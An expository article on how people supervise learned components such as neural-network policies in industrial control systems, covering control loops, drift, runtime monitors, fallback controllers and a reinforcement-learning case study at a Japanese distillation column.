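# Human oversight of machine-learned components in industrial control systems, and the expertise it requires

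## Learned components in industrial machines and the people who supervise them

An industrial control system keeps a machine or production process running. Sensors measure the machine or process, computers calculate the next adjustment, and valves, motors and heaters carry it out. Most of the computers are embedded systems, which sit inside the machine or plant and do one fixed job, usually under strict time limits. Engineers have traditionally written their programs line by line, but some control systems now also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error. Because nobody wrote down the rule it follows, people can't look it up when the plant behaves oddly. Human oversight of such a component means that people watch what it does, recognise when it goes wrong and have the means to correct it. How far they can do so depends on where the component sits,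 what it can control, and who understands which part of the plant.

### From the sensor to the valve

A water tank illustrates the parts of a control loop. The tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and the water should stand at a set point of 1.5 metres deep. Water flows in from elsewhere in the plant at a varying rate. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the set point, calculates a new position for the outlet valve and sends that position to the valve's motor. The level changes, and the loop repeats. Such loops have cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a reference work from the American standards institute on computers that act on physical equipment.

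The controller in a single machine is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs the same program repeatedly. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a paper on proving PLC programs correct, describes one pass. The PLC copies all its inputs into memory, so that the program works from one fixed snapshot of the plant. It runs the program from top to bottom and copies the results to the outputs. Then it handles communications and diagnostics, and resets a watchdog timer to confirm that the pass went properly. A pass typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds. A neural network inside the program has to run within that time, along with the rest of the pass.

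In a refinery or a chemical works, a distributed control system (DCS) ties together hundreds of control loops. Supervisory controllers send set points to local controllers, and operators follow the process on screens. NIST notes that small PLC installations generally lack a central server or an operator screen and run with minimal human involvement. A person supervising a learned component in such a machine may therefore have nothing to watch it on.

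The usual calculation inside a loop is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the error (here, how far the water stands above its set point), the controller changes the valve opening by

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

where an engineer chooses the three constants. Suppose that the inflow to the tank rises by 2 litres per second. The level then climbs by 1 millimetre every second. If each extra percent of valve opening lets out another 0.2 litres per second, the valve has to open by a further 10 percent. A controller with only the first term, set to add 2 percent of opening per centimetre of error, reaches that opening when the water stands 5 centimetres too high, and leaves it there. The integral term adds up the error over time and goes on opening the valve until the error has gone. The derivative term responds to the speed of the change and damps overshoot.

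Advanced process control works above such loops. It uses an explicit model of the process to predict the next minutes or hours, picks the series of moves that best meets its objective within the constraints, makes the first move, and then recalculates. Engineers often estimate the model's coefficients from tests on the plant, so the distinction between advanced process control and learned components is less sharp than the names suggest. But the engineers chose the form of the equations themselves, and can interpret a coefficient as a delay or as the strength of a valve's effect.

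People put fixed bounds around all of this. Operating limits keep everyday mistakes small. They might hold the tank's valve between 10 and 90 percent open, whatever the controller calculates. An interlock is a separate protective function that prevents an accident, though it usually stops production too. For example, a float switch near the tank's rim can shut the inlet regardless of what the controller commands. In process plants, the larger protective systems often have their own sensors, logic and actuators, as NIST explains, so that a failure of the ordinary control system does not disable them, although some newer designs let the two communicate.

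### Where the learned components are

Engineers commonly sort plant equipment into the numbered levels of the Purdue model. Level 0 contains field devices such as sensors and valves, and level 1 contains PLCs and other local controllers. Level 2 covers the supervision of one line or process, including the DCS and operator screens, and level 3 covers the supervision of the whole site. Business networks are above level 3. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued guidance with partners that lists uses of AI for each level. In most of these uses, the AI classifies, predicts or recommends.

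As a milling machine warms up, its frame and spindle expand, and the tip of the tool shifts by some hundredths of a millimetre. A thermal correction can use a model fitted to temperature readings from the frame to estimate this shift, which the machine's controller then subtracts from the commanded position.

*Ti-iLSTM* (Joshi, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) puts an anomaly detector on a PLC built around a Raspberry Pi with 4 gigabytes of memory. The detector is a small neural network that reads ten signals from a water plant over a few successive moments and flags combinations that make no physical sense, such as a running pump with no change in its tank's level, or an open valve with no flow. The team trained it on a laptop with recordings from one test plant, then ran it unchanged on recordings from another. No live process depended on the result. The team also labelled the data using three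 hand-written rules like the pump-and-level check, so the high scores measure agreement with those rules more than success at detecting real faults or attacks.

A quality predictor estimates product quality from signals the machine already has. *TwinCAT Machine Learning*, a product page from the German controller maker Beckhoff, describes a student project on bolt anchors, in which a press wraps a metal sleeve around the neck of a bolt. Workers had mostly checked the sleeves by hand with a gauge. The model classifies every sleeve as under-enclosed, acceptable or over-enclosed from machine data, without new sensors.

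A policy is the rule a controller uses to turn measurements into actions. A learned policy may set the valves of a process itself, running either inside a controller or on a separate computer that reads measurements from the distributed control system (DCS) and sends commands back to it.

Hardware that can run learned components in industrial control is on sale. According to Beckhoff, a compact network can run inside the control program in hard real time, in step with the machine's cycle, while larger networks run in a separate process with a graphics processor and respond in near real time. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3* (2019) already gave response times under 100 microseconds for small networks. The availability of this hardware does not show how many plants use learned components for control. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI in these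 systems as still mainly an addition to a conventional core.

### Advice and action

An advisory model produces a number, an alarm or a suggested set point that a person may or may not act on, while a model that acts changes the plant unless somebody stops it. The mathematics may be identical. Beckhoff describes a large Chinese producer of instant noodles whose line uses a model to check packets in real time and send the result through an electrical output. The wiring determines whether a signal like that lights a lamp or pushes a packet off the belt.

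Forecasts make this distinction even less clear. The same company has a model that estimates wind direction and speed 10 to 20 seconds ahead, so that a turbine can start turning early. A fixed program moves the turbine, but a wrong forecast would point it the wrong way. Before the Hannover trade fair of April 2026, IndustryEMEA's *Natural language control reaches industrial motion systems* previewed a demonstration in which a language model generates instructions and a real-time controller executes them. Liu and colleagues likewise keep AI out of direct real-time control, which they consider too risky, and have it write the control program instead.

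### Training, drift and retraining on the tank

Anomaly detectors and quality predictors mostly learn from recorded examples. The training procedure compares the model's answer with the right one and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to shrink the difference. A policy for the tank has no right answers to copy, so reinforcement learning trains it through a great many attempts, usually in a simulator first, and gives each step a score, called a reward.

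For the tank the reward might be minus the square of the level error in centimetres, minus one tenth of the square of the valve movement in percent. The simulator starts with a random level and inflow. The network picks a valve movement, the simulator works out the next level from the water that came in and went out, and the reward follows. After many such runs the training algorithm has shifted the weights towards movements that led to a high total, in which later rewards count slightly less than early ones:

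r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1.

Training produces a function from measurements to valve movements, stored as perhaps a few thousand weights. The function reflects the trade-offs that somebody wrote into the reward. With the figures above, a step with a 3-centimetre error and a still valve loses 9 points, and a step with a 1-centimetre error and a 10-percent jolt of the valve loses 11. Whether a still valve justifies an extra 2 centimetres of error depends on what is downstream, and a process engineer knows that better than the person who runs the training.

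Suppose scale then builds up in the outlet valve, so that each percent of opening releases 0.15 litres per second instead of 0.2. When inflow rises by 2 litres per second, the policy still opens the valve by the 10 percent that worked in the simulator. Outflow rises by only 1.5 litres per second, so the level rises by 1.5 centimetres per minute. A PID loop would correct this, because its integral term keeps adjusting the valve while any error remains. A policy whose inputs don't include a running total of past errors may let the tank settle at the wrong level. This is an example of drift, the loss of accuracy as the plant, its materials or its sensors move away from the training data. Sensor drift can be harder to spot. If the level sensor starts to read 5 centimetres low, both the policy and the PID loop will hold the tank 5 centimetres too high, while the screen shows the target of 1.5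 metres.

Joshi and colleagues' detector missed about 1 in 100 anomalies in data from the plant it had learned from, and about 6 in 100 in data from the other plant. This gives an idea of how much a sudden change of surroundings can affect a detector.

Few industrial products let a model keep learning unattended, though that is the obvious remedy. *Module adds AI to industrial controls and I/O*, in Drives & Controls, describes a Siemens module that plugs into the company's PLCs and runs a trained network from a memory card. Until someone changes the card, the same input gives the same output, so earlier test results still apply to the model, though they may no longer apply to the plant. Beckhoff lets its customers load a newly trained model remotely without stopping the machine. That model is also fixed between replacements, so much depends on who tests and approves each new version. Liu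 and colleagues' paper proposes continual learning from live operation, but its demonstration used three coloured lamps to represent a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. If a component did keep learning, the version in the machine would soon differ from the one engineers had tested.

### Who knows what, and who may change it

Job titles and permissions differ from plant to plant, but five kinds of knowledge recur.

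Operators run the plant during a shift. They know how long the tank takes to respond, what the pump sounds like when it draws air and which alarm usually means nothing. They can change set points within a permitted range, switch a loop to manual and, if the design allows it, order the fallback, which is the return from the learned component to conventional or manual control. They do not normally change the program.

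A process engineer works on a scale of months and years. They can explain why the set point is 1.5 metres and what would happen at 1.8, and can have the recipe, operating limits or equipment changed through a formal procedure. The control engineer owns the program and the tuning. In the traditional sequence Liu and colleagues describe, engineers select the PLC, install and wire it, write and simulate the program, and adjust timers, counters and PID loops on site. The controller then carries out a largely fixed task until somebody re-engineers it. Maintenance technicians know the state of the instruments. They change little or no software, but a technician who fits a new sensor with a slightly different response changes the data a learned component depends on, possibly without knowing the component exists.

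The data scientist knows where the training data came from, what errors the model made in testing and how to retrain it, but may not notice that a recorded state of the plant is physically impossible, and seldom has authority over a running process. Vendors would like to make this role optional. In the video *TwinCAT 3 MLC* (June 2026), a Beckhoff product manager presents a tool with which PLC programmers train and deploy neural networks on their own data. The main example is a classifier for metal parts, trained on about 200 images and right in more than 95 percent of the cases considered. Such a tool can choose and fit a model, but someone still has to judge whether 200 images cover what the line will produce in winter or with a new supplier's steel.

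The people who supervise a machine each know different things about it. When a level sensor reads 5 centimetres low, the data scientist sees ordinary inputs and a small error. The operator may notice a wet floor by the overflow pipe, and the technician can prove the fault with a dipstick.

### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight

People use "human in the loop" for many arrangements. NIST applies it to monitoring stations where a person reads the sensor values and decides what to do. In factory research, it can mean that workers give feedback to systems that adapt to their fatigue or workload, as Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) show in their survey, *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a stricter usage based on cause and effect. This usage is not a settled standard, but it fits machinery well.

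A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce effective output without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. If a model suggests a new position for the tank's valve and the valve stays put until the operator presses "accept", the operator is in the loop, even if he presses it without thinking. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its result by default and that person can prevent, change or override the result. In the same comparison, this person is a switch. The policy moves the valve by itself, and the operator can take the policy out of service. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between "acts if the human approves" and "acts unless the human objects in time", even though older scales of automation count the change as one more step.

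Work on the loop can be synchronous, asynchronous or anticipatory. An operator who watches the level and can step in at once works synchronously. A process engineer who reads the week's records and asks for retraining works asynchronously, and corrects only future behaviour. Anticipatory work means setting bounds beforehand, such as the 10 and 90 percent limits on the valve. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement only if people can review how the system has behaved and revise the bounds; a limit that nobody can revisit is part of the design. One person may hold several positions at once, such as being in the loop for a change of product and on the loop for the valve.

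For Baum and Laux, a human overseer is someone "systematically prepared for" the task and in a position to monitor the operation consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Being in or on the loop is therefore not enough. A person who approves every suggestion unread is in the loop but is not an overseer. An operator with a working off switch is on the loop, but is not an overseer if they have never learned how the policy fails or if their screen shows only the level.

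## Can anyone supervise a neural network inside a machine controller while it runs?

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who must be able to follow the operation and intervene. Kobi Leins, who studies new technologies and international law, and Anja Kaspersen, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, doubt that anyone on the loop of a complex AI system can do either. They explain why in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), a Carnegie Council essay written with nuclear warning in mind.

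### The argument and its move to manufacturing

Their example of a good supervisor is Stanislav Petrov, who served in the Soviet Air Defence Forces in 1983. When his equipment reported an incoming nuclear attack, he concluded that it was malfunctioning, because he understood the limits of the machine's analysis. By Leins and Kaspersen's account he had 30 minutes to decide, whereas today's automated systems decide in milliseconds. Their case against relying on a modern Petrov rests mainly on these premises:

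- People cannot read active code. Few specialists, if any, can review software embedded in another system while it runs.
- No one person understands the whole system, which includes the sensors, the actuators, the (often poor) historical data and the model, as well as the way they work together.
- The systems act too fast for anyone to challenge them. Remote supervision adds network delays and leaves out whatever the sensors do not record.
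- Attention fails. People who watch a mostly autonomous system get bored, and they tend to assume that it cannot go wrong.
- As automation spreads, people lose the skills they would need to question it.

Leins and Kaspersen conclude that involving experts from several disciplines throughout a system's development and use achieves far more than any human on the loop. They also want people to ask beforehand whether automation suits the problem. They wonder whether an operator today would have Petrov's power to override the machine.

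Eight months later, Fagan (2022) applied the argument to automated manufacturing in *On the Loop*, a column in the trade magazine Gear Technology. Many of his sentences are nearly identical to those of Leins and Kaspersen, whom the online text does not mention. He dropped Petrov and the loss of skills, changed "disastrous effects" to "costly effects", and added that AI requires an entirely different competence from machining. He also expects more people to work on the loop as automation becomes faster. The column contains no observations from a factory, so it adds no evidence for the argument.

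Neither text names the research behind its claims about boredom, and only experiments can settle how well operators maintain their attention and skill. The premise that nobody understands the whole system is true but proves little, because nobody understands all of a refinery either, and plants cope by dividing the knowledge among operators, engineers and technicians. The conclusion compares two groups of people, but the premises deal almost entirely with the weaknesses of one. Some arithmetic can test the remaining premises, about code and speed.

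### Reading the network

A policy for a process like the water tank might have ten inputs (the level, the inflow, the valve position and some of their recent values), two hidden layers of 32 units each, and one output, the valve command. Each hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and another number called a bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

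| Part of the network | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 10 × 32 = 320 | 32 | 352 |
| Second hidden layer | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 32 | 1,056 |
| Output | 32 × 1 = 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 1,376 | 65 | 1,441 |

At four bytes each, the parameters take up 5.8 kilobytes. Networks of this size run on very small hardware. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes forty policies converted into C code for a microcontroller, the largest with two hidden layers of 32 units. The policies needed between 536 bytes and 7.5 kilobytes of permanent memory, mostly for parameters, and at most 304 bytes of working memory.

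A printout of all 1,441 numbers would fill about four pages, and an engineer could read it in a morning without learning what the valve will do. The program that uses the numbers is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and it is the same for a good policy as for a dangerous one. The position of a number has no meaning, because the units of a hidden layer can be swapped, along with their connections, without changing the network's behaviour. The size of a single number also means little, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every valve command the same.

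Each hidden unit also switches between passing on its sum and passing on zero, depending on the inputs. Within a region of inputs where no unit switches, the network is an ordinary linear formula that an engineer could interpret. But 32 units with ten inputs can divide the possible inputs into as many as

C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,10) = 107,594,213

regions, where C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of 32, and the second layer can divide these further. Trained networks generally use far fewer, but the printout does not list the ones in use or show which of them the plant will visit.

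*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), written by certification specialists from aviation, rail and the car industry, attributes a model's behaviour to its training data rather than to its instructions. It covers only models trained beforehand on labelled examples, but the point applies equally to a policy trained in a simulator. Someone who wants to know why the valve opened will learn more from the simulator, the reward and the test results than from the weights.

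A verification program can do better than a human reader on a network this small. It can search the regions systematically and sometimes prove a statement such as "whenever the level is above 1.8 metres, the policy does not close the valve further". Engineers run this search before installing the network, and someone first has to know which statement is worth proving.

Industrial products don't assume that anyone will inspect the network. According to Beckhoff's preliminary 2020 manual for its inference software, which runs trained networks in the company's controllers, PLC programmers need no deeper knowledge of machine learning to integrate a model. They add it to the project as a function and use its result. The manual describes two proprietary file formats, a readable one and a binary one intended for delivery with the machine. The premise about active code therefore holds even for the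 programmer who installed the network.

### Outputs per shift

A controller with a cycle of 10 milliseconds produces 100 valve commands per second, or 2,880,000 in an eight-hour shift. A person who works the whole shift without a break and needs 30 seconds to compare one command with the state of the plant can check 960 of them, or one in 3,000.

Real products run even faster. In 2019, Beckhoff gave a cycle time of 50 microseconds for smaller networks. At that rate, a shift contains 576 million outputs, and the same diligent person checks one in 600,000. The cycle time is Beckhoff's own figure, and its announcement doesn't specify the network size.

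Researchers outside Beckhoff have come close to such speeds on TwinCAT, the company's control software. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) describes a neural network that holds a moving platform in the air with magnets. The network has 250 microseconds per cycle, and one late result counts as a hard fault, so the researchers report the worst execution time. They wrote their own module for the network because the real-time part of TwinCAT gives no access to external software libraries, and they made it eight times faster than a straightforward version.

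A neural network's worst-case run time can be much longer than its average. In *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026), a learned policy sets the coil voltages of an experimental fusion device once per millisecond. It took 0.056 milliseconds on average and 0.413 at worst, about seven times as long.

Low-cost hardware can be too slow to run even the network alone. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) reports a neural controller that took 32.1 milliseconds per evaluation on a low-cost microcontroller, or up to 63 milliseconds including the software that estimated the state of the process. The controller was fast enough for its purpose but would have missed several cycles in the example above.

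Leins and Kaspersen are right that nobody can look at each output at these rates, let alone approve it. But most outputs differ very little from the one before, so a person may not need to look at every one.

### Supervising behaviour

Operators supervise a PID loop without reading its code. They watch the level on a trend display, know roughly how it should respond when the inflow rises, and switch the loop to manual when it responds differently. This works whether the controller has three constants or 1,441 parameters. The essay's own example, Petrov, weakens its premise about code, because he read none while the alarm was on. He knew enough about the warning system to distrust its output, and he had the time and authority to act on his distrust.

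What counts is the speed of the process, not the speed of the controller. A person on the loop can prevent damage if

time until the fault is visible + time to understand it + time to act < time until damage.

Suppose the policy leaves the tank's outlet valve 10 percent too far closed, so water flows in 2 litres per second faster than it flows out. The level rises by 1 millimetre per second from its set point of 1.5 metres. An alarm sounds at 1.6 metres, after 100 seconds, and the water reaches a float switch at 1.9 metres after 400 seconds. Between the alarm and the switch, the operator has five minutes to look at the trend, suspect the policy and open the valve by hand. The operator doesn't have to read any of the 30,000 commands the controller issues in that time.

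By the same calculation, a person cannot react in time to catch the levitating platform. If the magnets lose all lift, the platform falls the first millimetre in about 14 milliseconds, which is fewer than 60 control cycles and shorter than human reaction time. A person can still forbid a risky movement beforehand or stop the machine afterwards.

Rare inputs cause trouble even in slow processes. A PID loop applies one formula everywhere, so experience with small errors carries over to large ones. Twice the error brings twice the proportional response, until the valve reaches its limit. A network may respond sensibly to every error up to 20 centimetres and wrongly at 25 because its training contained no such case. Weeks of good behaviour are weak evidence against such a fault, because the millions of outputs in a shift come from only a few different situations. Even if an operator has watched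 300 product changes go well, the network could still fail at one change in 100, since a network with that failure rate has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 changes without a failure. This calculation also assumes that future changes resemble past ones.

Replacing the model makes an operator's past experience even less useful. The change needs no restart, and according to Beckhoff's manual a script can trigger it automatically. The operator's expectations of how the policy behaves may then be based on a network that is no longer in the machine. A visible version number would help operators notice the change, and the software described in Beckhoff's *TF3810* can store one with the model.

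Drift usually leaves operators plenty of time to respond, but they may not see its effect. When a level sensor reads low, the screen can still look normal, and a bad thermal correction on a milling machine shows only when somebody measures the parts. Computing an explanation after each output takes extra processor time, and the explanation is based on the same wrong reading.

Watching behaviour is therefore a good answer to Leins and Kaspersen when the process is slow, its effects are visible, and the operator knows the range of conditions that the training covered. A water tank or a large furnace may meet all three requirements on most days. When a process doesn't meet them, an automatic system has to react before the operator does.

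### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is software that checks a learned component while it works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) draws on 136 academic and industry publications to describe a basic arrangement in which the monitor records the model's inputs and outputs and calculates measures that reveal a departure from normal. The monitor usually cannot check whether an output was right, because the right answer is not available at the time, so it relies on substitutes such as a change in the pattern of inputs.

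Such substitutes can miss important faults. If a new upstream unit sends more water into the tank than the simulator ever did, the inputs change. Specialists call this data drift, and a simple range check on the inflow may catch it. If scale builds up in the valve, the relation between opening and outflow changes, which is called concept drift. A range check may miss this for a long time because each measurement can stay within its usual range.

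A monitor would do better if it predicted the change in level from the measured inflow and the valve position, then compared the prediction with the measurement. At 50 percent opening, a clean valve releases 10 litres per second, while a scaled one, at 0.15 litres per second per percent of opening, releases 7.5. With the scaled valve, the level therefore rises 1.25 millimetres per second faster than predicted, a difference of 7.5 centimetres after a minute. This check cannot detect a level sensor that always reads 5 centimetres low, because the measured changes are still correct. Detecting that fault requires a second sensor or a measurement by hand.

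More general checks need more memory and computation. One way to recognise an unfamiliar combination of inputs is to measure its distance from stored training examples. With 10,000 examples of ten values each, the monitor needs 400 kilobytes of memory and about 100,000 multiplications per check, some 70 times as many as the network itself needs. A range check needs only 20 stored limits and 20 comparisons, but it misses new combinations of values that are each within their limits.

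A monitor that checks every cycle raises more false alarms when the controller runs faster. If each cycle takes 10 milliseconds and one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, there will be 288 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. Engineers can reduce that number by requiring several suspicious cycles in a row before the alarm sounds, but this also delays alarms for real faults.

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) asked ten practitioners who build critical systems how they decide what a monitor should check. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes each, and the participants included developers, a data scientist, a functional safety manager and two academics with industrial experience. The five companies worked on telecommunication networks, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and software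 for small connected devices. The team extracted 17 challenges from the transcripts and sorted them into six groups.

Several interviewees could not say how their models fail. In ordinary software, engineers trace how a fault in one part spreads to others and place their checks accordingly. Four interviewees saw only the model's inputs and outputs. The reason was sometimes commercial. One said, "That's because we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". Five had difficulty defining measures and limits for the monitor and were unsure how a model's confidence score relates to whether it is right.

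Embedded hardware further limits the choice of monitor. A developer of automated driving systems explained that a car has little spare computing power, so a monitor must use very little memory and computation or run on a separate device. A heavier monitor can make the system miss its deadlines. It can also reject correct results, which improves safety but makes the system less useful. Another interviewee objected that companies move all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when the two should share it. Heyn and colleagues agree and recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, partly because this could keep monitors smaller.

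Ten interviews can show that such problems exist but not how common they are. The companies' contact persons also proposed the interviewees, and none of the ten operated a plant. A larger survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), has since found similar complaints among 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 70 percent of whom had met problems in running systems. Many still monitored by hand because automatic tools were too complex or did not fit their purpose. Those with tools reported difficulty in setting alarm thresholds, extra work and fatigue from too many alerts. Only 6 percent of the deployments respondents named were on edge devices, the category closest to a machine controller, and 44 percent were on managed cloud infrastructure. Setting thresholds and handling alerts are unlikely to be easier on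 a controller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory.

The most recent review, *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), concentrates on embedded systems and covers 27 studies published between January 2020 and February 2026. Runtime monitoring was the most common method, appearing in 11 of them. The increase in the model's response time ranged from less than a millisecond to a substantial delay. Few teams measured memory or energy use, so an engineer choosing a monitor for a PLC would find little evidence to guide the choice.

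Gopinath and colleagues also point out that if a sensor was already faulty when engineers recorded the training data, a monitor can learn to treat its faulty readings as normal. The monitor may then miss the fault altogether. In one simulation of aircraft hydraulics that they discuss, a model was trained repeatedly on data affected by progressive sensor drift, and the share of real problems it found fell from 91.1 to 78.3 percent. They pieced the general pattern together from separate studies, and no single study demonstrates all of it. Independent reference data or a redundant sensor can prevent the problem.

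### A simple controller that takes over

An alarm is of little use if nobody has time to respond. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design, which pairs a complicated controller with a simple one that can take over automatically. The complicated controller runs the plant as long as the simple one could still bring it back from danger. A small piece of decision logic checks this in every cycle and switches to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible. The check depends on the state of the plant and not on the inner workings of the complicated controller, so nobody needs to define what counts as an unfamiliar input for a neural network.

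For the tank, the simple controller can open the valve as fast as the motor allows, up to its limit of 90 percent, and hand over to a PID loop when the level is back to normal. Suppose the inflow never exceeds 16 litres per second and the motor moves the valve by 5 percent per second. The worst case is a takeover with the valve at its lower limit of 10 percent, where it releases 2 litres per second and the tank gains 14. The valve needs 14 seconds to reach 80 percent, at which point outflow equals inflow. The surplus shrinks steadily to zero in that time, so the tank gains

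½ × 14 litres per second × 14 seconds = 98 litres.

In a tank with a cross-section of 2 square metres, this raises the level by 4.9 centimetres. If the float switch is at 1.9 metres, the decision logic has to take over at 1.85 metres at the latest. This takes one comparison per cycle, which any PLC can manage.

The guarantee depends on facts about the plant that can change. If the sensor may read 5 centimetres low, the threshold has to come down to 1.80 metres. If scale reduces the outflow to 0.15 litres per second for each percent of valve opening, the valve releases only 13.5 litres per second at 90 percent, and no threshold will protect the tank against a lasting inflow of 16 litres per second. Somebody who knows the valve has to notice this and lower the permitted inflow or have the valve cleaned.

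Simplex protects only against dangers that someone has described as a boundary, and a gradual decline in product quality is harder to describe that way than an overflow. Some processes have no simple controller that could return them to a safe state in time. On the levitating platform, the simple controller would have to work within 250 microseconds. The decision logic and the simple controller must also keep running if the network crashes or overruns its allotted time, which requires protected memory and a reserved share of the cycle. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees also mentioned the difficulty of protecting a safety function from interference on shared hardware.

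Because the protective part is small and written out in instructions, engineers can try to prove that it works. Dantas and colleagues' tool treats a PLC program as an endless loop whose inputs may take any value on each pass. It uses a method called k-induction to try to prove that a condition holds for the first k passes, and that whenever it holds for k passes in a row, it also holds for the next. If both proofs succeed, the condition holds for every pass.

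Even conventional protective logic, with no learned component, can need formal verification. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes the program that keeps people out of radiation areas at FAIR, a particle accelerator facility at the German research centre GSI. The program has too many possible configurations to test them all. Engineers at GSI wrote the requirements in formal terms, specialists at the research centre CERN checked the program against them, and a separate CERN team corrected the discrepancies. Such a proof covers only the logic, so technicians still have to check the sensors and wiring.

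Operating limits add protection before Simplex acts, and interlocks add it afterward. On the fusion device, the software maps every output of the network to a voltage within the coils' physical limits, but a wrong voltage within those limits still gets through. The tank's float switch is an interlock and acts last. It stops production, so plant operators prefer the simple controller to step in first.

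The network acts too quickly for the people on the loop to respond, but they have time once the simple controller has taken over. The technician can check the valve and the level sensor, and the process engineer can decide whether the policy may return to service. They first need to know that a takeover has happened and why. Of the 27 studies that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed, one described a system that notified an operator in plain language of an unfamiliar input, and none tested what operators did with such a message.

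## A distillation column in Yokkaichi controlled by a learned policy

A learned policy has moved the valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022, while operators watch from the control room. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022, owns the column. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, developed the policy with the plant's staff.

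The column separates butadiene from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Heat at the bottom turns part of the liquid into vapour, which rises and grows richer in the components that boil more easily. Some of the heat comes from a boiler and the rest is waste heat from other processes, which saves steam but arrives in varying amounts. The liquid also has to stay at a steady level, because fluctuations harm the quality of the product. These aims conflict, since extra heat boils off more liquid and lowers the level unless something else changes too. Rain, cold air and changes in the raw material also disturb the column.

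Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report on a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials. The staff had already tried to automate the job with the DCS and with advanced process control, according to interviews in Yokogawa's case study *"A world's first" is now routine*. A PID loop steers one measurement to one set point, so it cannot directly pursue an aim such as using as much waste heat as possible. Advanced process control can weigh several aims, but it needs an accurate model. In a joint announcement with JSR, Yokogawa (2022) lists rapid vaporisation, major changes in the raw material and changes in machinery as weak points of advanced process control, though it was promoting an alternative at the time. Yokogawa later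 compared the policy with manual operation, not with a new attempt at conventional control.

### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm that trained the policy, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a simulated plant for another bulk chemical.

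Dynamic policy programming stops the policy from changing too much at once. Suppose that a controller can move a valve by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percent, and at first chooses each move with a probability of 20 percent. After a trial, +1 looks best. Some methods would now switch to +1 altogether, on the strength of a few noisy samples. Dynamic policy programming subtracts a penalty for departing from the old policy. In simplified form, the new probability of a move a is

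p_new(a) = p_old(a) · e^(ηQ(a)) / Σ_b p_old(b) · e^(ηQ(b))

where Q(a) is the estimated total of future rewards after that move, and the engineer chooses η to make the changes bolder or more cautious. If η is 1 and the estimate for +1 is one point above the other four, its probability rises from 20 to 40 percent. A second trial with the same result takes it to 65 percent. One lucky trial therefore can't overturn what the policy has learned, and the algorithm can manage with fewer trials.

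The kernel is a formula that measures how similar two states of the plant are. The algorithm uses it to estimate the value of a state it has never visited from the values of similar states it has visited. The factorial part reduces the number of actions to consider. Two valves with five moves each allow 25 combinations, but ten valves allow 9,765,625. If the algorithm chooses separately for each of the ten valves, it has only 50 options to consider. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a successor that splits up the actions for the same reason.

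An experiment on real equipment gives a better idea of what such a method can do. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used FKDPP's parent algorithm, which lacks the factorial part, on a training rig with three water tanks. Water runs from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one, and the controller has to hold the bottom tank 30 percent full by moving a valve that feeds the top one. The reward at each step was

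R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

so a perfect level earned 3 points and an empty tank none. The controller chose among the five valve moves listed above every two seconds, 200 times per trial. Thirty trials took about four hours.

With four sensor readings per step, the trained policy brought the level to within 5 percent of the target in 82 seconds, while a PID loop took 208. The PID loop overshot, which is common with the 1942 tuning rule the team used. Afterwards, the PID loop held an average level of 29.96 percent and the learned policy 31.36, so the policy was faster but less accurate. With only one reading per step, the policy did not settle reliably.

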